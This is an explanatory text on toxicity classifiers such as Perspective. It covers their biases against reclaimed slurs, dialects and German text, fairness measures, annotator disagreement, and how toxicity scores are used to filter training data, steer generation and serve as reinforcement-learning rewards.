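Members of a group sometimes turn a slur against them into a term of solidarity or pride. Without context, a classifier has little basis for telling the two uses apart. *SLAyiNG* (2025) introduces a dataset of queer slang whose examples had all been judged harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's public comment data labelled 7.81 per cent of them toxic, and another classifier, HateBERT, labelled 31.16 per cent toxic. Examples with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some other slang scored just as high. One term is a sexist obscenity in mainstream English but high praise in queer slang, and the classifiers apparently scored it only on its mainstream meaning.

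Members of a community do not always agree about reclaimed slurs either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three slurs that some Black, LGBTQIA+ and women speakers have reclaimed. They chose 100 texts for each slur and recruited 21 annotators, each from a community that had reclaimed the slur they annotated. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. It was 0.45 for the Wikipedia comments from which Perspective was developed.

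Chance and colleagues also asked the annotators whether they would report each text if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for authors outside the group. The service had no information about authors, so in effect it scored group members' texts as if outsiders had written them.

The annotators were few, came from networks of AI researchers and had no training for the task, so the exact agreement figures may not hold elsewhere. Short tweets also leave out much of what a friend of the author would know. In interviews, though, annotators attributed some of their disagreements to their own past experiences with the words, and training or more context would not necessarily remove those disagreements.

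Classifiers can also score counterspeech as disrespectful when it quotes a hateful remark. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) reports that teaching classifiers to tell quotation from attack reduces these errors. However, people can then hide their own hostility behind a quotation. They may also use counterspeech to harass political opponents, so a classifier that never flagged counterspeech would miss some harassment.

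### When the language changes the score

*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the classifier Perspective missing an insult. The sentence "___, let it go!" scored 0.10 with a severe Hindi obscenity, spelled in Roman letters, in the blank, and 0.97 with the equivalent English obscenity. Indians commonly mix the two languages online, so an Indian user could receive the Hindi insult in an English conversation and the score would still be low. Yet "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

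To look for such errors systematically, Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for locally distinctive words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective had scored as toxic. They inserted these words into 33 template sentences and recorded how the scores changed. They also asked 25 people in each country to judge words from the list. The judgements mostly matched their expectations, but in Nigeria people found a group of words including "feminist", "africans" and "maggot" more offensive than predicted. These scores date from 2021 or earlier, and Jigsaw has since retrained Perspective.

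Scores for German text seem to be too high overall. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) scored about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries. To test whether German speakers were simply ruder, the researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The originals typically scored 0.085 higher than their translations.

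Italian tweets kept almost the same scores when the program translated them into English, which suggests that machine translation did not soften the swearing. The researchers report similar results when they translated Italian tweets into German and English. Even summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher in German. Together, these checks make it unlikely that German speakers' manners explain the higher scores.

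A site with a removal threshold of 0.7 would remove roughly ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. Setting a higher threshold for German would not fix everything. The ten most common exact scores accounted for more than a tenth of all scores for tweets from the German-speaking countries, which suggests a technical fault. Nogara and colleagues ruled out umlauts and found no particular words responsible, but they could not inspect the model to find the cause.

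The bias also casts doubt on earlier comparisons between countries. Nogara and colleagues mention research that found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones. Some of that difference may have come from Perspective.

### Rebalancing the data and measuring the errors

In the invented table, 30 of the 50 comments containing "gay" are toxic. Adding 250 harmless ones would bring the share down to 10 per cent, the same as for the whole collection. Dixon and colleagues did this for the identity terms most overrepresented in toxic comments, using 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which are almost never toxic. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier might otherwise have learned that long texts are not toxic.

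To test the result, they wrote template sentences, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled the gaps with about 50 identity terms. This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Every term appeared in the same sentences, so any difference in errors between terms had to come from the terms. They measured the differences with

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

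where FPR is the false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and FPRₜ is the same rate for sentences containing the term t. If the overall rate is 10 per cent and the rate for "gay" is 40 per cent, "gay" adds 0.30 to the total. A classifier that treated all the terms alike would score 0.

The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages instead raised it slightly, so the balancing caused the drop. With about 50 terms, a single classifier's total can't exceed 50, so the published totals are presumably sums over the ten classifiers the researchers trained for each version. If so, the typical term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the change and 10 after it. The balancing barely reduced general performance, but most of the gap remained.

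*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* proposes rebalancing by giving existing examples different weights in training instead of adding text, and reports results comparable to those from changing the data. Both methods work best when someone can name the words at risk, and an expression like "his ass" would not appear on a list of identity terms. Neither method corrects the labels of annotators who misread a dialect. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) warns that making identity terms more prominent to a classifier may lead it to flag people who report the hate speech they have received.

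Measuring errors separately for each group is useful even when nobody knows how to fix them, because overall accuracy can hide them. In Sap and colleagues' smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3 per cent) than on white-aligned English tweets (87.5 per cent), yet it wrongly flagged AAE tweets as offensive five times as often as white-aligned ones. Annotators had presumably called most of the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier that flagged them too readily could still be right about nearly all of them.

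Ranking measures can hide bias too. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that scores every comment containing "short" too high. Among those comments, the toxic ones still usually rank above the harmless ones, and the AUC (the chance that a toxic comment outranks a harmless one) is 0.93, the same as for "tall". The bias appears only when the comments are ranked alongside other comments. Mixing each group's comments with an equal number drawn from the whole collection gives an AUC of 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for "tall". Borkan and colleagues later developed a set of such measures that need no threshold.

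Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ask how a classifier's prediction would change if a text named a different group. They note that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. This test needs no labels, so biased annotators can't distort it. But it assumes the two versions should score the same, which is not true of slurs or of jokes that depend on who the target is.

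### Keeping the disagreement

Hartmann and colleagues want a successor to Perspective whose score reflects how far people agree. A fraction label does this only crudely. A comment can score 0.5 because half of every group objects to it, or because everyone in one group objects and nobody in another does. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the disagreement is a matter of personal taste or a conflict between communities.

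Another approach is to predict each annotator's vote separately and combine the predictions only at the end. A site could then decide whose predicted votes to count. Sap and colleagues recommend research on modelling individual annotators, or people with particular identities and beliefs. They also mention "digital juries" as an alternative to leaving moderation decisions to platforms alone.

Such models need many ratings from each person. In the study of 571 posts, six people annotated each post, so the 173 participants rated an average of about 20 posts each. That is little evidence about any one person's taste. Grouping people by identity provides more data but assumes that members of a group think alike. Chance and colleagues' results suggest that a model of "the Black annotator" would often predict a consensus that does not exist.

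Affected communities can also help define harmful speech. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) asked gender-queer people to label statements containing reclaimed slurs, so that they would have a say in what counted as harmful to them. The paper gave these annotators an explicit definition of harm. It also acknowledges that it is unclear how many community members, or what proportion of them, must call a slur's use harmful before it counts as harmful.

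Hartmann and colleagues argue that a definition can be legitimate without consensus, as long as its makers document systematic disagreements instead of averaging them away. This is more realistic than expecting a community to agree, but it requires collecting information about annotators' identities and beliefs, which puts their privacy at risk.

### Choosing among the groups

Suppose the town forum has two groups of readers. In the first, 80 per cent find the swearing reply to the shopkeeper toxic and 30 per cent find the courteous sneer toxic. In the second, the figures are reversed. If 60 per cent of the annotators come from the first group, the swearing reply scores 0.60 and the sneer 0.50. If 60 per cent come from the second, the swearing reply scores 0.50 and the sneer 0.60. Neither ranking contains a measurement error, and adding annotators in the same proportions would only make each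 ranking more precise.

The forum could publish both groups' scores, but it would still have to decide what to do with the comments. Both comments disappear if it hides anything that either group scores above 0.7, and both stay if it hides only comments that both groups score above 0.7. Publishing both scores moves this choice from the people who build the score to the people who use it, which is an improvement if the people using it know their readers.

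Giving every group equal weight isn't neutral either. Sap and colleagues' participants with stronger racist beliefs saw less racism in anti-Black posts, so counting their votes equally would lower those posts' racism scores. Most people would discount those votes, but the reason for doing so is moral and doesn't come from the ratings. Another option is to defer to the people a remark is about, because they have the most at stake. This seems right for slurs, although Chance and colleagues' annotations show that it may not produce a single answer. It may not be possible for swearing on a town forum, which may not be aimed at anyone.

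As Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, so Perspective's users could not find out which choice of annotators they had accepted. Outsiders can show that the service scores a dialect too harshly, but they cannot tell whether the cause was the annotators, the instructions they received or the comments they saw.

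## Filtering training data and guiding generation with a toxicity score

The classifiers' errors affect more than comment sections, because developers also use toxicity scores to choose the text a language model learns from and to influence what it writes. In a 2023 Tech Brew interview, *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Researchers call such efforts detoxification, meaning any method that lowers the toxicity score of a model's output.

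### Measuring a model's worst output

The standard test, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), uses the 100,000 half-sentences from the web that Pozzobon and colleagues later rescored. The model generates 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 words or word pieces long, and Perspective scores them. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

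The table shows invented scores for three prompts, with four continuations each instead of 25.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any score of 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council will meet" | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.20 | 0.20 | No |
| "My neighbour thinks the shop" | 0.10, 0.62, 0.07, 0.15 | 0.62 | Yes |
| "He leaned over the till and yelled," | 0.55, 0.30, 0.90, 0.71 | 0.90 | Yes |

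The expected maximum toxicity is (0.20 + 0.62 + 0.90) / 3, or 0.57, and the toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67. Only four of the twelve continuations score 0.5 or more, and the average score is 0.32. Both measures describe the model's worst output, which makes sense for a product with many users. But readers can easily mistake them for measures of its typical behaviour.

OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. GPT-3, a much larger model, did no better, at 0.52 and 0.50. GPT-2 could have a toxicity probability of 0.48 even if far less than half of its text was toxic. If every prompt were equally risky, a rate of 2.6 per cent per continuation would be enough, because with 25 continuations per prompt the probability is 1 − 0.974²⁵, or about 0.48.

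Perspective learned from comments written by people, and it was less reliable on text written by a model. When three of the researchers rated samples of 100 texts, their ratings correlated with its scores at 0.83 for web documents and 0.65 for GPT-2's output. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that scores tended to agree better with human ratings when the continuations were longer. They point out that cutting a text off after a fixed length can leave a fragment such as "ass" at the end, which may set off the classifier.

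### Removing text before training

A language model first learns from a large collection of text, called a corpus, in a stage known as pretraining. In corpus filtering, developers score every document in the corpus and drop those above a threshold before training starts. Welbl and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, did this with C4, a public corpus of web pages. They trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model on the full corpus and on three filtered versions. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

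| Documents dropped | Share of C4 kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Stricter filtering lowered the toxicity probability but discarded rapidly increasing amounts of text. Only 0.6 per cent of the documents in C4 scored 0.5 or more. The strictest filter removed 78 per cent of the corpus, so more than 99 per cent of what it removed scored below 0.5, which Perspective rates as probably harmless.

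The researchers measured the damage by the model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. With the strictest filter, the loss on documents scoring below 0.1 rose from 2.30 to 2.47, so the typical probability of the right word fell by about 16 per cent. On documents scoring 0.5 or more, the loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52, and the typical probability fell by about 59 per cent. The filter was meant to make the model worse at predicting abuse, but the model also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its overall loss was roughly that of a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent.

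Developers who already have a trained model can instead train it further on clean text. Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with about 150,000 documents, and its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. This takes much less computation than training a new model, though the model has still been trained on the toxic text in its original data.

### Reweighting the next word

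Other methods leave the training unchanged and intervene while the model generates text. Banning a list of offensive words lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability only from 0.48 to 0.43. Scoring whole continuations works better. Welbl and colleagues had their model trained on unfiltered data generate up to four continuations, stopping as soon as a separate classifier scored one below 0.01. If none scored that low, they kept the one with the lowest score. This reduced the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05, a larger drop than the strictest training-data filter achieved.

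Guided decoding acts earlier, on the choice of each word. A language model gives every possible next word a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, adjust the logits with the help of two further language models:

new probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

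Here z stands for the original model's logits. The logits z⁺ come from an "expert", a model fine-tuned on comments that no annotator called toxic, and z⁻ come from an "anti-expert", fine-tuned on comments that at least half the annotators called toxic. The number α, which the researchers set to 2, controls the strength of the adjustment. The formula is equivalent to multiplying each word's original probability P by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the word's probabilities under the expert and anti-expert, and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

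Suppose a model has written "The shopkeeper's figures are" and is choosing between two words. The probabilities in the first three rows are invented.

| | "incomplete" | "idiotic" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, P | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Expert, P⁺ | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Anti-expert, P⁻ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (P⁺/P⁻)² | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| P × (P⁺/P⁻)² | 1.536 | 0.064 |
| New probability | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The expert and anti-expert only reweight words that the original model already considers likely, so they can't introduce a bizarre word just because it sounds polite. They can steer a sentence before anything offensive appears. In the researchers' example, the anti-expert gives "her" more weight than "his" after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither word is offensive, but "her" leads towards violence. This method probably misses courteously worded contempt too, because the anti-expert has few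 examples of it to learn from.

On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the method cut the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 0.520 to 0.128. It matched the best earlier method even when its anti-expert was trained on only about 650 toxic comments. Human raters judged its text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10 per cent more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. This difference is smaller than the drop in toxicity probability partly because raters compared randomly chosen continuations, most of which were presumably harmless to begin with, while the automatic measure depends on the worst of 25.

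Newer methods use a predicted score directly. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) describe the general form in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*. A separate model predicts a score r for the text that would result from each candidate word, and the method adds βr to that word's logit z. They call the separate model a reward model, although nobody trains the language model to increase the reward. Suppose r measures how harmless the finished text is likely to be, and is 0.9 after "incomplete" and 0.3 after "idiotic". With β at 5, the odds in favour of "incomplete" grow by a factor of e^(5 × 0.6), or about 20, from 1.5 to about 30. Its probability is then about 0.97.

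To make such predictions, the reward model has to score unfinished sentences. In a method called reward-augmented decoding, researchers cut off each labelled comment at every possible point and train the reward model to predict the whole comment's label from each fragment, giving longer fragments more weight. The method is effective but slow, because the reward model must run once for every candidate word, or 20 times to choose one word from 20 candidates. Troshin and colleagues' version scores all the candidates in one run and performed about as well on detoxification.

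*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) goes further and estimates how the rest of the text is likely to unfold. It reports a toxicity probability of 0.015 for GPT-2 Large with this method, against 0.254 without it. The comparison with older methods is unreliable, though. The paper's table gives further training on clean text a toxicity probability of 0.360, which makes it look worse than doing nothing. That figure is identical to the one in Liu and colleagues' study, where the untreated model scored 0.520, so the further training had helped. Perspective's retraining may account for some of the difference between the two baselines.

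### Steering the model's activations

Activation steering changes the calculation that produces a model's probabilities. Each layer of the model represents each word as a long list of numbers called activations. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains a common way to find the direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in the trait, average the activations at one layer separately for each side of the pairs, and subtract one average from the other.

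Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (2, 5) for respectful replies and (4, 1) for contemptuous ones. The direction towards respect would be (2 − 4, 5 − 1), or (−2, 4). To steer with a strength of 0.5, the researchers would add (−1, 2) to the layer's activations at every word the model writes. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same. Steering requires no retraining and almost no extra computing time.

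In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) steered Olmo-1B, a small open model, away from toxicity by intervening in the 30 components whose activations best separated toxic text from harmless text. On RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity score (here from 0 to 100) fell from 31.15 to 24.83 with weak steering and to 13.33 with strong steering. Weak steering raised the model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.60 to 2.63, while strong steering raised it to 2.88, making the model noticeably worse at predicting that text.

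Adarsh and colleagues studied what else changes in the text when someone steers a model. They steered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2) towards or away from 11 behaviours, such as conscientiousness or seeking wealth. They then used another language model to compare the steered and unsteered text on 15 aspects of discourse, including formality, depth of reasoning and use of evidence. The change was significant in 424 of 495 statistical tests. Steered text tended to be more ambiguous and to contain more contradictions and metaphors.

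Toxicity was not among the 11 behaviours, and with so many examples even small changes can be statistically significant. The language model's judgements also agreed only moderately with a human annotator's on most aspects, with an average kappa of 0.48. Still, the finding matters for civility, because making a model gentler may also make it vaguer. A reply that no longer points out the gap in the shopkeeper's figures is less respectful of her argument, however kind its tone. Researchers tend to check for side effects with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and measures how surprising a text is to a model. That check would probably miss this vagueness, because perplexity correlated with the changes at 0.38 at most.

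The researchers could undo much of the damage by adding another direction that pushed the affected aspect back. When steering had moved one of six aspects from one end of the scale to the other, this reversed about 78 per cent of the changes and kept the intended behaviour in about 93 per cent of the texts. But someone has to notice a change before correcting it.

Another remedy is to steer only when necessary. *GAPS* (2026) adds gates meant to turn steering on only when the text so far contains something toxic. On Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, models with gates scored noticeably higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than constantly steered models with the same toxicity. On the smaller Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, the gates made little difference to MMLU scores.

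### What the lower scores cost

Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate their detoxified models' text. On average, human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective's scores, and the text remained about as grammatical and comprehensible as before. But the raters increasingly disagreed with the high scores that remained. After strong detoxification, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

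We would expect this if a method removes a larger share of real abuse than of false alarms. Suppose 40 toxic and 10 harmless continuations out of 1,000 get high scores, so 80 per cent of the high scores are right. If only 3 toxic and 7 harmless ones still score high after detoxification, 30 per cent are right. Trying to reduce the remaining ten would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless text. In the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2 per cent of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

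Filtering the corpus also made the models worse at predicting text about some groups of people. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414), but filtering raised the loss more for the women. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering raised the loss most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also raised the loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in English typical of white Americans. The unfiltered model was already worse at African-American English, which makes up about 0.07 per cent of the documents in C4.

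When developers filter a model's output instead of its training data, this kind of damage may barely show in the loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per word on a text of n words by more than −(ln ε)/n. If a filter rejects 99 out of 100 texts mentioning women actors, ε is 0.01, so the loss per word on a 100-word text can rise by at most 0.046. Few people would notice that change in a table of results, even though the model would have almost stopped writing about those women.

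In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar problems in GPT-2 with several methods. One of these, which repeatedly adjusts the model's activations to satisfy a toxicity classifier, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They also tested GeDi, a form of guided decoding, on tweets in African-American English and their equivalents in white-aligned English. Perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets without detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting they plotted.

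That setting is extreme, but people also noticed the difference when they read the text. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, and crowdworkers compared the completions with those of ordinary GPT-2. Detoxification usually made the writing worse, and more so after prompts in African-American English. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject after these prompts. A person who wrote to such a model in African-American English would get a less relevant answer, and might learn to write differently to get a better one.

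Xu and colleagues trace the problem to toxicity labels that are biased against African-American English and against mentions of minorities, so a larger model would not necessarily avoid it. But part of the apparent gap may come from the scoring. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their most strictly filtered model with tweets, Perspective gave its output a toxicity probability of 0.22 after tweets in African-American English and 0.14 after tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters found almost no toxicity after either kind of prompt, and no clear difference between them.

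### Whether toxic text should stay in the corpus

Given these drawbacks, it is unclear whether developers should remove toxic text at all. Li and colleagues tested the opposite approach by adding posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum known for abuse, to a fixed amount of text from C4. When 4chan made up 10 per cent of the corpus, the toxicity of the unsteered model rose from 31.15 to 46.08. But the model also seemed to represent toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so the researchers could steer it away from toxicity with less damage to its other abilities.

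| Training text | Steering | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (0–100) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Medium | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 7.11 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the model that had learned from 4chan was about as toxic as the clean model with medium steering, and its loss was lower (2.65 against 2.72). This advantage nearly disappeared in the next comparable pair, where the clean model scored 13.33 for toxicity with a loss of 2.88 and the 4chan model scored 14.28 with a loss of 2.85. But the benefit remained large for the same pair on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, where the clean model scored 19.82 and the 4chan model 8.19. The benefit also appeared when the researchers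 trained the models to favour replies that another AI model had rated highly, instead of steering them.

The experiment used a small model and a small corpus, and raising the share of 4chan data above 10 per cent made the steered model more toxic again. The benefit also depends on somebody applying the steering. Without steering, the model is considerably more toxic than one trained on clean text. This may be acceptable for a company that controls its own chatbot, but it is a poor trade-off for a developer who publishes the model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without steering.

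Filtering may work better against some dangers than others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological weapons produced models that lacked the dangerous knowledge and were hard to retrain to acquire it. Filtering out toxic text gave no such lasting protection. This may be because building a weapon requires specific facts, which a model can't supply if it never learned them, while an insult needs only ordinary words and a hostile attitude.

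Developers still filter, but they disclose little about how. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind have reported filtering with Perspective, and Cohere has used a related method. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found toxicity classifiers among the filters described for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering out harmful text in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. They conclude that developers have shifted effort from pretraining data to post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour. The newest models in the review date from 2024, so practice may have changed since.

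They also ran several filters on samples of web text from 2024 and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. The classifier used for OLMo's corpus removed 0.9 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 0.3 per cent of those of Western men. Part of this gap reflects pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. Perspective, at a threshold of 0.8, removed 0.13 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 0.11 per cent of those of Western men.

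A developer who has to replace Perspective will remove different text depending on which alternative they choose. In the same samples, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, the classifier from OLMo's corpus flagged 2,649, and the open tool profanity-check flagged 2,155. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that OLMo's classifier flagged, so switching from one to the other would change most of what is removed from the training data.

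## Training a model with a toxicity score as reward

Reinforcement learning changes the model's own probabilities, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. Once training ends, the model runs without the classifier. Filtering instead changes the text a model learns from, while guided decoding and steering adjust its output each time it writes. Most of the published reinforcement learning experiments used small, old models such as GPT-2, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the method and its weaknesses don't depend on the model's age.

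### One training step

Each training step starts with a prompt, often one of the half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. The model continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-2 Large wrote up to 48 tokens, and Perspective scored the result. The reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, so a reply that scores 0.20 gets a reward of 0.80.

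The KL penalty then reduces this reward. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the probability P₀ that it would have given the same reply to the prompt x, and the model in training supplies its own probability P. The full reward is

R(x, y) = 1 − T(y) − β ln[P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the replies the model writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the original model. In practice each token carries its own share of the penalty, and the toxicity reward arrives at the last token.

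Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour thinks the shop" and the model has generated two continuations. The scores and probabilities below are invented, and β is 0.1.

| | "has its sums badly wrong." | "is lovely, lovely, lovely." |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Reward before the penalty | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Probability under the original model | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Probability under the model in training | 0.002 | 0.002 |
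| Logarithm of the ratio | 0 | 3.00 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.30 |
| Full reward | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Based on toxicity alone, the gushing reply gets 0.18 more reward than the other reply. But the model in training writes it 20 times as often as the original model did, and the penalty for this leaves its total reward 0.12 lower than the other reply's. The gushing reply ranks lower whenever β, the weight on the penalty, is above 0.06.

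Training should ideally stop at the model that maximises the average full reward, whose probabilities are proportional to P₀(y | x) × e^((1 − T(y))/β). In the example, the original odds of the gushing reply against the other were 1 to 20. With β at 0.1, the ideal model multiplies these odds by e^(0.18/0.1), or about 6, raising them to roughly 3 to 10. The model in the table already writes both replies equally often, so training has gone too far. With β at 0.05, the multiplier would be about 37, and the ideal model would write the gushing reply nearly twice as often as the other. Wu and colleagues observed this trade-off when they tried several values of β. A heavier penalty gave more fluent text (lower perplexity) but higher toxicity.

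The step ends by updating the model according to the advantage, which is the sampled reply's reward minus the reward the model would normally get. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) uses as its baseline the reward for the reply the model produces when it always picks the most likely token. If that reward is 0.70 and the sampled reply's reward is 0.80, the advantage is 0.10, and the update makes every token of the sampled reply more likely. If the advantage is negative, the update makes those tokens less likely.

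Wu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that uses a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward. PPO also limits how much one batch of replies can change the model. If the limit is 20 per cent, a successful token whose probability has already risen by that much gets no further increase from that batch. The KL penalty restrains the total change over training. Training took 200,000 replies and about 22 hours on two processors.

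### A reward for each sentence

Suppose a chatbot answers the shopkeeper: "Thank you for the figures. Only an idiot would believe them. The council meets on Tuesday." If the reply gets a toxicity score of 0.55, its reward is 0.45 before the penalty. That reward applies to the whole reply, although only the second sentence is an insult. The model can still learn that insults cause low rewards, but only slowly, over many replies. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

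To locate the toxic part, Wu and colleagues scored the text after every sentence. The reward for a sentence is the score before it minus the score after it:

rⱼ = T(y₁…yⱼ₋₁) − T(y₁…yⱼ)

The scores here are again invented.

| Sentence | Score before | Score after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for the figures." | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| "Only an idiot would believe them." | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.75 |
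| "The council meets on Tuesday." | 0.80 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| Total | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 |

The score after one sentence is also the score before the next, so the intermediate scores cancel when the sentence rewards are added. The total is the score of the empty text, taken here as 0, minus the score of the whole reply, T(y). This is always 1 less than the whole-reply reward of 1 − T(y), and subtracting the same constant from every reply's reward doesn't change their ranking. So if later rewards count in full, the same model is best under both schemes, which differ only in how they divide credit among the sentences. This is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 can shorten training without changing the best policy, as Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*.

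The third sentence receives a reward of 0.25 even though it contains no apology. Perspective scores all the text so far, so adding a neutral sentence after the insult lowers the toxicity score. This is partly reasonable, since a model that has just insulted someone should at least stop. But changing the subject earns the same reward as apologising if both lower the score equally. The model can't increase its total reward by insulting someone and then adding neutral text, because the full reply totals −0.55, while the thanks alone would have totalled −0.05.

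That is exactly true only without discounting. Wu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 per token with this reward, so a reward that arrives 20 tokens later directly counts for about 36 per cent of its value, and the rest has to come from the value model's forecasts. Their limit of 48 tokens leaves room for only a few sentences, so the experiment shows little about long replies.

Cao and colleagues located the toxic words more precisely. They used a separate language model, the critic, to mark the toxic passages in each finished reply, and gave the tokens in those passages their own rewards. In the chatbot's reply, a good critic would mark only "idiot". The policy (the model in training) learned from a weighted sum of the Perspective reward for the whole reply (weight 1) and the critic's rewards (weight 0.5).

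### Gains in toxicity, fluency and speed

Wu and colleagues compared their two rewards with GeDi and DExperts, two guided decoding methods. They measured toxicity by taking the highest Perspective score among four continuations of each prompt and averaging it over the prompts. Earlier studies took the highest of 25, so the figures are not comparable with theirs.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
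|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| One reward per reply | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

A single reward for the whole reply cut toxicity by about a third, slightly more than DExperts did, and harmed fluency far less. The sentence rewards cut toxicity by 58 per cent and barely changed perplexity or the variety of the text, measured by how many of its two-word sequences were distinct.

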